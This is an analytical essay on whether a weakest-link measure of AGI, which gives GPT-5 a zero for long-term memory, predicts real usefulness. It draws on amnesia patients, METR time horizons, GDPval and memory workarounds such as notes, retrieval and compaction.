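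Nobody appears to have published the ten ability scores for Opus 5, so its AUC is unknown. However, a system that scores zero for memory storage can have an AUC of at most 38, even with perfect scores for everything else. If Opus 5 still has that zero, its AUC is at least 52 points below its ARC-AGI-2 score, and the two measures no longer match. They could still match only if Opus 5 had gained a good deal of long-term memory along with its skill at puzzles.

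An earlier mismatch appears in Fourati's appendix, where he applies his measure to 17 benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. Gemini 3 Pro gets an AUC of 67 there but scores 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Because the inputs are different, this doesn't refute the comparison for GPT-5, but it shows that an AUC has no general tendency to match puzzle scores.

Choosing a newer test would not solve the problem. ARC Prize reports that Opus 5 scores only 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal. No single measure can match both 30 and 90. The software around the model can also change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in one harness and 99.9% in another.

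### Correlations across people

Fourati also cites evidence from psychology that people who do well on one broad mental ability tend to do well on the rest. He takes this to mean that the abilities reinforce one another, and infers that a measure of intelligence should not let strength in one ability make up for weakness in another.

The correlation is real, but it describes differences between people. Whether two abilities are complements depends on how one person's work changes when one ability changes and the other doesn't. Schoolchildren with large vocabularies also tend to be good at arithmetic, partly because good schools teach both, but that doesn't mean a child needs a large vocabulary to multiply 7 by 8.

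Two abilities can correlate across people and still be substitutes. Suppose hikers who read maps well also tend to have a good sense of direction, because both improve with practice outdoors. A hiker who loses her sense of direction can still get home with the map. The correlation would be the same if she needed both abilities, so we can't infer from it whether one can substitute for the other.

In his 2025 paper, Reynolds explains that better evidence would require degrading one ability and measuring the effect on the others. Researchers can't ethically do this to people, so his own suggested weights rely on correlations, but they may be able to do it to AI systems. In his later paper, he adds that the statistics behind lists of human abilities show which scores go together but don't identify an internal mechanism.

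Abilities are also correlated in AI systems. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests, in which models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. A likely reason is that developers train some models with much more computing power, which improves many abilities at once, as a good school improves both vocabulary and arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that AI abilities correlate closely with the amount of computing used in training.

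The pattern among AI systems may not be stable either. According to Reynolds, a preliminary analysis by Krakauer found that a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. That share fell to 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

GPT-5's profile is more direct evidence. A language model can evidently get full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing without storing new memories, whether or not a person could.

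Fourati cites research which found that limits on working memory or mental speed can hold back reasoning and learning. This supports his argument more directly than a correlation between test scores, but the research concerns people, and neither of those abilities is long-term storage. Even if the finding applied to AI, it would support a link between particular abilities, not a formula that treats all ten alike.

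### Uses for a strict measure

Fourati has better arguments for his measure when the question is whether a system should be called "general". The word implies that the system can handle whatever comes up, and an average of 58 does not show that one of the ten abilities is missing. Similarly, a driving examiner fails a candidate who cannot stop at a red light, however well he parks, because the licence would let him drive anywhere.

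*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* likewise treats parity across the whole profile as a condition for certifying a system under this kind of definition. Psychologists set the ten abilities in advance, so a company can't drop the one its model fails and certify it on the rest. A strict rule suits that purpose. Since a system either has every ability or it doesn't, the minimum would arguably suit it even better than the AUC.

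The AUC is more useful for tracking progress towards that standard because, unlike the minimum, it responds to improvement in every ability. It rises most when a developer closes a serious gap. Fourati recommends publishing the average alongside the AUC, says that no single figure fully captures general intelligence, and warns that any total depends on which tests go into it.

The choice of formula may matter less for ranking models than for judging how good each one is. When *ATLAS* compared 26 models on long texts, switching from the harmonic mean to the average or the geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. But the comparison used three kinds of score from one type of test, and a model with a true zero on one ability could move much further.

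Someone deciding whether to use a system needs a rule that depends on the job. Reynolds imagines a law firm that tests an AI research assistant on two kinds of request. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of memos after a lawyer's review, and no memo may cite a source that nobody can find. On questions about termination clauses, 1 memo in 200 has a defect. On questions about reasonable notice, 18 in 200 do, and two of the memos cite sources that nobody can find.

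The firm can use the assistant for termination clauses and keep it away from questions about notice. It should not average the two results, because good work on termination clauses does not help a client with a question about notice. It also should not reject the assistant altogether because of the worse result, since failure in one kind of work does not make the assistant worse at the other. Within each kind of request, the weakest-link rule applies strictly, because good paragraphs do not make up for a false citation.

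## What a zero measures and what it predicts

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under test conditions that Hendrycks and colleagues chose. People use language models under other conditions, often with files, search and saved notes. The zero can show that poor memory holds back the product only if the score carries over from the test to everyday use.

### How graders test memory

The ten points for memory storage come from nine small tests. The test of linking faces, voices and names is worth 2 points, and each of the others is worth 1. In one version, a grader shows the system several faces with names, waits until it has had 48 hours' worth of experiences, then shows it a face and asks for the name. The system must also say when a face is new to it.

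To test procedures, the grader teaches the system an invented, named cipher and later asks for a message in it. Another item tests whether new facts replace old ones. A user mentions that she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155, and a week later the grader asks for a calculation that depends on her weight.

Hendrycks and colleagues give internet search as their only example of a forbidden tool. They do not say whether the ban covers the feature in some chatbots that saves notes about a user and copies them into later sessions. A chatbot with this feature could probably remember a user's weight, so GPT-5's zero suggests the graders switched off any such feature or did not count it.

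Without saved notes, a model with frozen weights would fail in a new session after one minute just as it would after a week, so the 48-hour delay makes little difference. The length of the delay would matter a great deal for a person, because human memory fades gradually.

### The case for switching off workarounds

A psychologist testing a woman's memory doesn't let her consult her diary, because the result would then depend on how well she keeps it. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the same principle. They want to find out whether a system has each underlying ability, and they might not learn this from an ordinary task, because the system could complete it with a different ability.

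They also think the workarounds are poor. A very long context window is expensive and can overload the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant parts of the text.

Another workaround is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's context window. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that RAG hides two weaknesses. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. They accept that RAG can search private documents, but say it is no substitute for the integrated memory that real learning requires. They worry that people who mistake such workarounds for real abilities will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

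A grader may switch off workarounds during a test for the same reason a psychologist would, to learn about the ability itself. That is a better reason than the workarounds' poor quality, because if they work badly, a test with them switched on would show that.

### Is a chain of thought a workaround?

The ban on workarounds is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the model sometimes writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A model that cannot multiply two long numbers in one step can write down each partial result and use it in the next step. This uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in calculation, which fits the description of a capability contortion. Yet the graders allowed it and gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics.

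Heavy use of computation can't distinguish the two cases, because long chains of thought also require a lot of it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. They also can't object to all added parts, since they suggest that an add-on set of weights might give a model long-term memory.

They could reply that a chain of thought comes from the model itself, whereas a search engine is a separate product. That would justify the ban on internet search, but it works less well for a file of notes that the model writes and reads for itself. The file differs from a chain of thought mainly in that it survives the end of the session, as a long-term memory should.

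Reynolds has a better reply, because his rule does not depend on where the aid is located. A grader tests the system with the aid working, then with the aid damaged (for example, with 30% of a database corrupted or missing), and finally with no aid at all. If performance falls by less than 20 percentage points at each step, and the system keeps roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, the aid is "compensation" and extends a real ability. If performance falls by more than 30 points at the first step, or collapses at the second, the aid is a contortion. He illustrates the rule with invented figures for two systems that look up facts:

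| | Aid working | Aid damaged | No aid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 45% | 20% | contortion |
| System B | 80% | 70% | 65% | compensation |

The rule is clear, but it may not support the way Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5. A model that solved most mathematics problems with a chain of thought but very few without one would not satisfy the rule, so its marks for mathematics would be in doubt.

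The verdict is also fixed in advance for an ability with a true score of zero, because no aid for it could count as compensation, however reliable the aid was. Suppose a system remembers 80% of what it needs with its notes and nothing without them. Reynolds allows a loss of less than 20 points at each step, or less than 40 in total, and this system loses 80.

Suppose a driver with very poor eyesight drives safely in glasses but could not drive without them. Under this rule her glasses are a contortion, but the licensing authority lets her drive as long as she wears them. The authority needs to know how well she sees with her glasses on and how likely she is to lose them on the road. For an AI system, it is useful to know both how bad a failure would be, which the rule measures, and how often it would happen.

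### The notebook argument

Reynolds accepts that notebooks make people more capable, not just that they make them look clever. He says people can use a notebook day after day, and if they lose it they can still function, only less efficiently. That is true of someone with a good memory, but a woman with severe memory loss might write every name, address and appointment in a notebook that she always carries. She looks up her sister's address when she wants to visit, while her neighbour recalls his brother's, and both arrive. If memory is whatever lets people use what they learned last week, her notebook counts as memory, and it seems arbitrary to say that she has no memory of the address just because it is on paper.

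The main objection is that the notebook does only part of what memory does. It contains only what she thought was worth writing down. She also has to realise she needs it before she opens it, whereas her neighbour might walk past a bakery and suddenly remember that his brother is allergic to nuts. If her sister moves house, the old address stays in the notebook until she crosses it out.

These two views of the notebook agree about what it can do and disagree mostly about the word "memory". Someone choosing an AI system can ignore the word and ask which parts of the job the notes will cover, since they would handle the address well but the bakery badly.

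### Testing a model or a whole system

Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model and measuring the system around it, including its tools and interface. Their jaggedness index compares a model without tools to people without tools. They call this a simplification, because in practice both will probably have calculators and search engines. They say a profile of the deployed system may be more relevant.

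*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Google DeepMind, proposes its own list of ten abilities and recommends testing the whole system with its built-in tools. One reason is that companies often do not disclose how their systems work, and the core model may be hard to separate from the rest. Another is that a score for the model alone would be an increasingly poor guide to how the product performs. The team also notes that the human brain has specialised parts, and that we test people without disabling any of them.

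Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to keep track of information over time, and they deliberately ignore how a system does it, so a built-in file of notes would count. A chatbot with such a file could score zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues and do well on Burnell's, and both results would be correct. Burnell and colleagues have not yet shown this with a real product, because the three profiles in their paper describe invented systems.

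Burnell and colleagues admit that testing whole systems also creates problems. The score depends on the harness, which is like rating a person as more intelligent because they picked up a calculator. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the grader learns that it can search but not whether it knows any history. At minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

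Allowing notes in a memory test changes what counts as human level. A person with a notebook can reproduce a phone number after a month, so an AI system with notes would have to be very accurate to match her. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort the test allows.

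The published zero measures the model without its aids, which is the right test for a researcher who wants to know whether anyone has solved continual learning. But the weakest-link inference is about usefulness, so it requires a score for the whole system, which is also what a customer would need to know what a product can do.

### What a score of zero hides

A system that scores zero earned none of the ten points, but it may still have remembered something. In the word-set test, for example, the pass mark is 90%, so a system that recalled 16 of 20 words would earn no point, just like one that recalled none.

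Many people might fail this test too. Reynolds suggests, as a rough guide, that people tested on their memory for events typically retain 85% of the material after 24 hours and 70% after a week. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues requires better recall than that after 48 hours' worth of experiences.

GPT-5 probably remembers nothing between sessions when its weights are frozen and its tools are off, so the thresholds are unlikely to have lowered its score. They would matter for a later system that learned a little from experience, because it could improve a great deal before its score rose above zero.

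Reynolds proposes an index that would register gradual improvement. The grader teaches the system some new items, tests it immediately, and tests it again in new sessions after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. For each item and each delay, the retention is

r = min(1, later score / first score)

and the index is the average of all these values. A system that recalled all 20 words at first and 16 of them later would have a retention of 0.8 instead of a zero.

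A zero also doesn't show where the failure occurred. Burnell and colleagues separate learning (acquiring new information) from memory (keeping it). A system that never stored an address and one that stored it and then lost it would both fail, but a developer would have to fix them differently.

The score also combines several kinds of memory that have little in common. Burnell and colleagues distinguish knowledge of facts, memory for events, memory for skills, and remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when you get to the shop. Some of these are much easier to replace with written notes than others. The examples below are a rough guide, not measurements:

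| Kind of memory | Example | What a note would need to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | a phone number | the number |
| Faces and voices | the name of yesterday's visitor | a picture or recording, with the name |
| Events in order | whether a user mentioned her move before or after her new job | a dated record of every conversation |
| Standing instructions | a comma before the last "and" in every list | the rule, plus something that brings it up whenever it applies |
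| Skill from practice | judging which complaints are urgent | often something that nobody can put into words |

People find exact recall hard, but a computer file can store a phone number perfectly. Skill gained through practice is much harder to replace, because people can't always explain it. An experienced nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is getting worse without being able to say how she knows.

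None of the nine tests clearly covers that kind of skill. The cipher test comes closest, but it uses a procedure that the grader has already put into words, so a note could store it. A product with good notes might therefore earn many of the ten points without getting better at its job with experience.

### People with severe memory loss

Evidence about people can help show what a very low memory score predicts. In developmental amnesia, early damage to the hippocampus leaves a child with very poor memory for events. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* summarises a 1997 study by Vargha-Khadem and colleagues of three young people with this kind of damage. The three had great difficulty remembering specific events, but their intelligence, literacy and general knowledge were normal.

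A later paper, *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018), reports the same pattern in a group of 18 patients. Their average IQ was 95, within the normal range, but their average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for a matched control group. On the usual scale (mean 100, standard deviation 15), a score of 61 is 2.6 standard deviations below average. The patients had normal working memory, literacy and numeracy, and did very well on vocabulary. They did very badly on a test of everyday memory that included remembering a name, a story, a simple route and a message to deliver. These tasks closely resemble some of the items that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

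One patient, whom researchers call Jon, often visits the laboratory in London. One day the lift at the underground station was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he had no memory of the climb and said that he had taken the lift. When someone asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned a general fact about his trips but could not remember the trip he had just made.

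These patients show that a severe weakness in one kind of memory doesn't have to reduce a person's other abilities. This is evidence against comparing a mind to an engine whose worst part limits its total power.

But the weakness limits the patients' daily lives. According to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, children and adolescents with the condition cannot become as independent as their peers, and they rely heavily on family and teachers. Jon went to a normal school until he was 18 and has a verbal IQ of 108. Yet *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that his memory makes it difficult for him to work, and that at 28 he had a job as a gardener's assistant.

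*Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that another patient, H.C., graduated from a mainstream high school and completed a year of technical college, but left a culinary course after a year. Students drop out for many reasons, so her case is weaker evidence than Jon's. She also had a normal number of close relationships and was engaged at 23.

Jon may be the closest human equivalent to the system Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, which scores 90% but has amnesia. His experience supports their expectation that amnesia would severely limit such a system. His poor memory may well be what limits the work he can do, even though it did not stop him from learning to read or count. But these patients came to doctors' attention because of their memory problems, and people with similar damage who managed well might never have seen a specialist.

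Researchers also disagree about how normal the patients' factual learning is. The review *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* says many regard the 1997 cases as the most compelling evidence that people can learn new facts without remembering events, but it reaffirms that the hippocampus is critical for factual knowledge. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe an experiment in which Baddeley and colleagues showed Jon old newsreels. After one viewing, he recalled much less than two people of similar age and IQ.

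### From patients to language models

People with developmental amnesia go on learning facts throughout their lives, but a language model with frozen weights does not. A closer parallel may be P.S., a woman whose hippocampus was damaged at age 40. Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that her vocabulary and her knowledge from before the injury were relatively normal, but that she knew less than other people about words and celebrities that had become known since. A language model's built-in knowledge also stops at a certain date, but P.S.'s ability to learn new facts was only impaired, whereas the model's weights don't change.

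In other ways the model is better off than the patients. Its context window can hold far more text than a person can keep in mind, and its harness can supply a record of earlier work at the start of every session. An amnesic gardener would have to remember that such a record existed and then find it. The human cases make it plausible that an otherwise capable system could struggle to work independently because of poor memory, but we can't infer from them how large the effect would be for AI.

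To learn what a zero predicts, researchers would have to compare AI systems' scores with their results in practical work. Morris and colleagues warn that users and policymakers may struggle to tell what a high or low score means in practice until someone shows that systems that do well on cognitive tests also do well on practical tasks. They think a system probably needs some minimum level of memory or planning ability to have a large effect on society, however good it is at mathematics, but they don't estimate that minimum.

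Burnell and colleagues agree that the links between abilities and practical work still need evidence. They see good theoretical reasons to expect such links, since a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long, multi-step tasks. But they insist that anyone who deploys a system should also test it on the work it will do, and use the cognitive scores to help explain its failures. A company that wants AI to answer customers' emails could test it on last month's emails. If most of the bad replies went to customers who had written before, poor memory would be a likely cause, but if most quoted the wrong price, better memory of past conversations would probably not help much.

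## How much long-term memory different kinds of work require

The weakest-link inference assumes that valuable work demands long-term memory. To check this, we need a way to rate what a task demands and evidence of how well skilled workers perform when they know nothing about a job's history.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate test questions on 18 scales of demand. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person needs to answer it.

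Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can meet each level as can meet the level below it. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. The same question can rate differently on different scales. For example, suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Asking where Sally will look for the marble might be a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

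GPT-4o rated the 16,108 questions using a written description of each level with three examples. To check its ratings, five team members rated 50 questions for each scale and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where a score above 0.7 counts as good.

Zhou and colleagues then estimate a model's ability on each scale. They group the questions by level, leave out any question that makes a higher demand on another scale, and plot the share that the model answers correctly at each level. They fit an S-shaped curve to these points and take the level where it crosses 50% as the model's ability. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of hard science questions to the test would lower the model's average mark but leave its estimated ability about the same.

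A simple way to predict whether a model will fail a question is to check whether any of its abilities falls short of what the question demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. This method resembles the ratio of scores to demands described earlier. For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program learns from its model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure, so the researchers don't have to assume that the largest shortfall alone determines the outcome.

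To judge the predictions, suppose we pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The accuracy measure is the probability that the program gave the first question the better chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the program with a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to predict success directly from the text of each question:

| Questions to predict | Using the demand ratings | Using the text |
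|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings are more useful when the questions are unfamiliar, as they would be for an employer with a new task. But the predictions lose more accuracy for some models than for others. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, the predictions' accuracy falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because too few questions were hard enough to make the best models fail. Today's leading models are stronger than o1, so they would probably need even harder questions.

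None of the 18 scales rates long-term memory. Adding one would not help much with these questions, because each comes in a single prompt and none depends on an earlier session, so nearly all would get a 0. A useful memory scale would need tasks from the middle of ongoing work, and raters would have to estimate how much worse an equally skilled person new to the work would do.

The scale for time also shows why a long task does not necessarily demand memory. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten easy additions that must all be right. They take longer than a single addition and leave more room for error, but require no more skill with numbers. Similarly, a task can take a week without depending on anything that happened before it began.

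### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a task an AI agent can complete. An agent is a model in a harness that lets it act step by step, and a task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time.

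*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, fits much the same kind of curve as Zhou and colleagues, with the logarithm of human time as the only demand. If a task takes people a time t and the agent's horizon is h, its chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1, the agent has a one-in-three chance on a task twice as long as its horizon and a two-in-three chance on a task half as long.

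METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times as long.

Memory of earlier sessions did not contribute to this rise. An agent begins each of METR's tasks with instructions, and often with some code, data or documents, but it has no earlier session to remember, so a better long-term memory would not have helped Mythos Preview here. Many software tasks that take an expert a whole day evidently don't require memory of the day before.

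The figures need some care:

- A horizon of 16 hours does not mean that the agent works alone for 16 hours. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the hours are those of a human expert.
- A success rate of 50% is too low for most employers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that its tests cannot give a confident horizon for rates as high as 95%.
- METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January and May figures are not strictly comparable.
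- METR described its results from June 2026 as not robust, and it does not appear to have published a horizon for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.
- The tasks come from one field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 228 software tasks, all designed by hand. It finds that human time is a good guide to how hard these tasks are for AI overall, though the pattern has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

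The time horizons also can't show that whole jobs can be done without long-term memory, because METR chose tasks that stand alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that these tasks need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project. Context here means information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the instructions nor known to most outside experts. METR used a task only if at least one person had completed it from the instructions given, which would have excluded tasks that only a long-standing colleague could do.

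The tasks differ from everyday work in other ways too. A program scores the answers, few tasks carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. A web designer's client, by contrast, may change her mind about a design she has already approved.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that a long enough horizon might solve the problem of context. New employees often start to be useful after about a month (167 working hours), so an AI system with a one-month horizon might pick up context the way they do and then do work that depends on it.

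That is plausible for a month-long task that includes finding out how an organisation works. But a month-long task could also be self-contained, like writing a large program to a fixed specification, and success at it would be little evidence of an ability to pick up context. Even when the task does require learning about the organisation, an employee still has that knowledge in the second month, while a system that cannot store memories has to learn it again.

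### Contractors and maintainers

METR's researchers also tried AI on real work, which gives some idea of how much context is worth. They took five issues, meaning requests for a fix or a change, from one of their own software projects and split one of them in two. They recorded how long the project's maintainers, the staff who look after its code, took to resolve each issue. For four of the six, they also timed outside contractors:

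| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Three AI models attempted the same issues, and their success rates were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, but much lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11, the easiest for the maintainers, required writing simple comments in ten files. They finished it in less than five minutes, but no model fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* concludes that time horizons may correspond better to the labour of a person with little context. A model with a 90-minute horizon could therefore have about a 50% chance of completing a job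 that takes an insider five minutes.

The ratios range from 6 to 19, but the extra time, found by subtraction in the last column of the table, is always between about one hour and an hour and a half. The contractors seem to have needed a fixed period of around 80 minutes to find their way around, whether the job itself took 5 minutes or 20.

If that pattern held more widely, a task's length would be a poor guide to how much memory it needs. An extra 80 minutes makes a 5-minute fix take 17 times as long but adds only 3% to a 40-hour project. The need for memory would depend instead on how often the worker comes back to the same place. A maintainer could resolve six 5-minute issues in half an hour. Six strangers who each took one issue would spend eight and a half hours in total, and so would one contractor who forgot everything after each issue.

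Four pairs of times are very little evidence. There is no contractor's time to compare with the one issue that took a maintainer several hours, so the fixed extra time is a guess for anything longer than 20 minutes. The contractor's solution to issue 8 still needed changes, so the true extra time for that issue was longer. The maintainers may also have been better programmers.

The comparison may also overstate how much memory would help an AI system. Contractors lost some of their time because they did not know the project's tools, whereas the models showed knowledge of the tools but struggled with the surrounding code. Much of that context was in the files, where a system that reads quickly could find it without long-term memory. The three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) all date from 2024, and newer ones can probably navigate unfamiliar code much better.

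### Shorter instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, gives weaker evidence about context but covers many more jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. The median task among the 220 that OpenAI released publicly takes an expert five hours. In blind comparisons, other experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, to be as good as or better than the human work 47.6% of the time.

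So in 2025, an AI model could already match professionals on nearly half of these tasks with no memory of the client or the firm. But Patwardhan and colleagues had removed the need for such memory. A reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that another professional could complete each task with the context provided. The test also excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily write down.

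Even within this test, the models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. No task had an earlier session, so the decline can't come from forgetting one. The experts more often complained that a model didn't follow the instructions, formatted a document badly or got a figure wrong.

Patwardhan and colleagues then cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average by removing details such as where to find data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts and had particular trouble working out the context.

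This shows that a full brief is valuable to GPT-5, but not that a model needs a long-serving employee's memory. The experiment removed instructions rather than knowledge built up on the job, and it did not compare GPT-5 with people who had only the short prompts. Someone who had written the same report every month would know the format without being told. But even a new employee could find the right column in a spreadsheet by looking for it, and GPT-5 had the spreadsheet. Memory can still matter for writing the brief, because the person best placed to write it is often the one who remembers how the work went last time.

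### The daily stranger

One way to judge how much memory a job requires is to imagine an equally skilled stranger taking it over every morning. The stranger can read everything written down about the job but knows nothing else about it. Employers do something similar when they hire supply teachers and temporary office staff.

**One-off products with full instructions** require little long-term memory. For example, a translator might receive a washing machine manual, a list of approved technical terms and a deadline. A different translator could do the next manual just as well, and neither needs to have met the manufacturer. Most tasks in GDPval and METR's tests are of this kind.

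**Long projects with good written records** would be somewhat harder without long-term memory. A programmer who maintains a city's payroll software has the code, a dated list of past changes and years of bug reports. Someone with no memory of the project could work from these, but would spend part of each day reading them and would sometimes find gaps. If nobody wrote down why the program treats night nurses differently from night porters, for example, they might mistake the difference for an error and remove it.

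**Roles that depend on months of unwritten knowledge about people** would suffer most from a lack of long-term memory. A hospital director's personal assistant knows which callers may interrupt a meeting, and that the head of finance is usually annoyed when she writes "fine". The director has never written most of this down, partly because he can't tell in advance which details will matter. A replacement who remembered nothing from the day before would keep putting the wrong callers through.

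Job titles are an unreliable guide to how much long-term memory work requires. A translator who has worked with one novelist for twenty years may rely on memory as much as the director's assistant does. The assistant also books trains, which a stranger could do from a short list of the director's preferences. The premise that valuable work demands long-term memory is therefore false for many paid tasks, though true for a good part of some jobs. We can't tell from GDPval or METR's tests how large that part is across the economy, since both leave out the tasks that would show it.

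### Why revenue says little about the jobs not attempted

Buyers also tend to choose tasks that need little long-term memory. A hospital trying out AI will probably start with tasks like translating leaflets, and leave answering the director's phone to a human assistant. AI companies can therefore earn more every year from a product that retains nothing between sessions.

Suppose employers in a town spend $10 million a year on self-contained tasks and $30 million on roles that depend on unwritten knowledge. AI's share of the self-contained work rises from 5% to 50%, and prices stay the same. The AI companies' revenue grows tenfold, from $500,000 to $5 million, even though AI has taken over none of the tasks that need memory. Revenue would have grown by the same amount if the other roles had been worth nothing, or $300 million, so we can't use that growth to estimate how much a better memory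 would be worth.

Records of how people use AI have the same limitation. A shop with steps at its entrance has few customers in wheelchairs, so a survey of its customers will find few complaints about the steps. Similarly, if users have learned not to give a chatbot work that depends on last month's conversations, its usage records will contain few memory failures. Morris and colleagues consider building capability profiles from the tasks people actually use AI for, but warn that such a profile would lag behind events.

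Selection may also make memory more important over time. While plenty of self-contained work remains, an AI company can grow by doing that work more accurately or more cheaply. In the invented town, once AI does nearly all of the first $10 million, further growth must come from the other $30 million. The shadow price of memory could then rise even if neither the models' memory nor the town's work had changed.

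However, something other than memory may be keeping AI out of those roles. Along with tacit knowledge, Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that involve personal information, specialised company software or communication between people, all of which are part of the assistant's job.

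## Working without long-term memory by means of notes, retrieval and long contexts

Some valuable work demands long-term memory, but an AI system may be able to do part of it without having the ability. Engineers commonly use five replacements. All of them leave the model's weights alone and put text about earlier work back into the context window. They differ in what they store and when the model reads it:

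| Replacement | What it stores | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Long context window | everything so far, word for word | at every step |
| Summary | a shortened version of the session | once the window is nearly full, and from then on |
| Progress file | what the agent has done and what is left to do | at the start of each session |
| Search over stored documents | past conversations and files | when a search picks out a passage |
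| Written procedure | how to do one kind of task | when such a task comes up |

### Long context windows

A model with a large enough context window could keep its whole history with a user in its context. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

Some rough arithmetic supports him. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, a little over a working week. An employee works about 1,000 hours in the first six months. Reading for all of that time would cover 15 million words, or 20 million tokens, enough to fill 20 million-token context windows. The true figure could be lower, since few people read all day, or much higher, since video of meetings and screens fills a window far faster than text.

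Larger windows are expensive. For every token in the window, the model keeps intermediate results in its processors' memory, so twice as much text takes up twice as much memory. In the standard design, the model also compares each token with itself and every earlier one. A text of n tokens therefore requires

n(n + 1) / 2

comparisons, and ten times as much text requires about a hundred times as many. Amodei considers longer windows an engineering problem that needs no new research. Patel was less confident, because windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but, in his view, had stayed in roughly the same range since.

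Models also use long context windows less well than short ones. Anthropic describes a gradual decline in which a model remains capable but becomes less precise at finding information and reasoning across distant parts of the text. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a developer trains a model on short texts and then offers it with a longer window.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrapped up its work too early as it neared what it treated as the limit of its context window, a problem Anthropic calls "context anxiety". The next model, Opus 4.5, mostly did not do this, although it had no more long-term memory than Sonnet 4.5.

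### Summaries of earlier work

When a context window is nearly full, the harness can have the model summarise the session and continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The summary stays in the window, so the model doesn't have to look for it, but anything the summary leaves out is no longer in the window.

Patel (2025) gives an example from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He and the agent would work hard to make a piece of code faster, but after compaction the agent would often undo the change because the summary had left out the reason for it.

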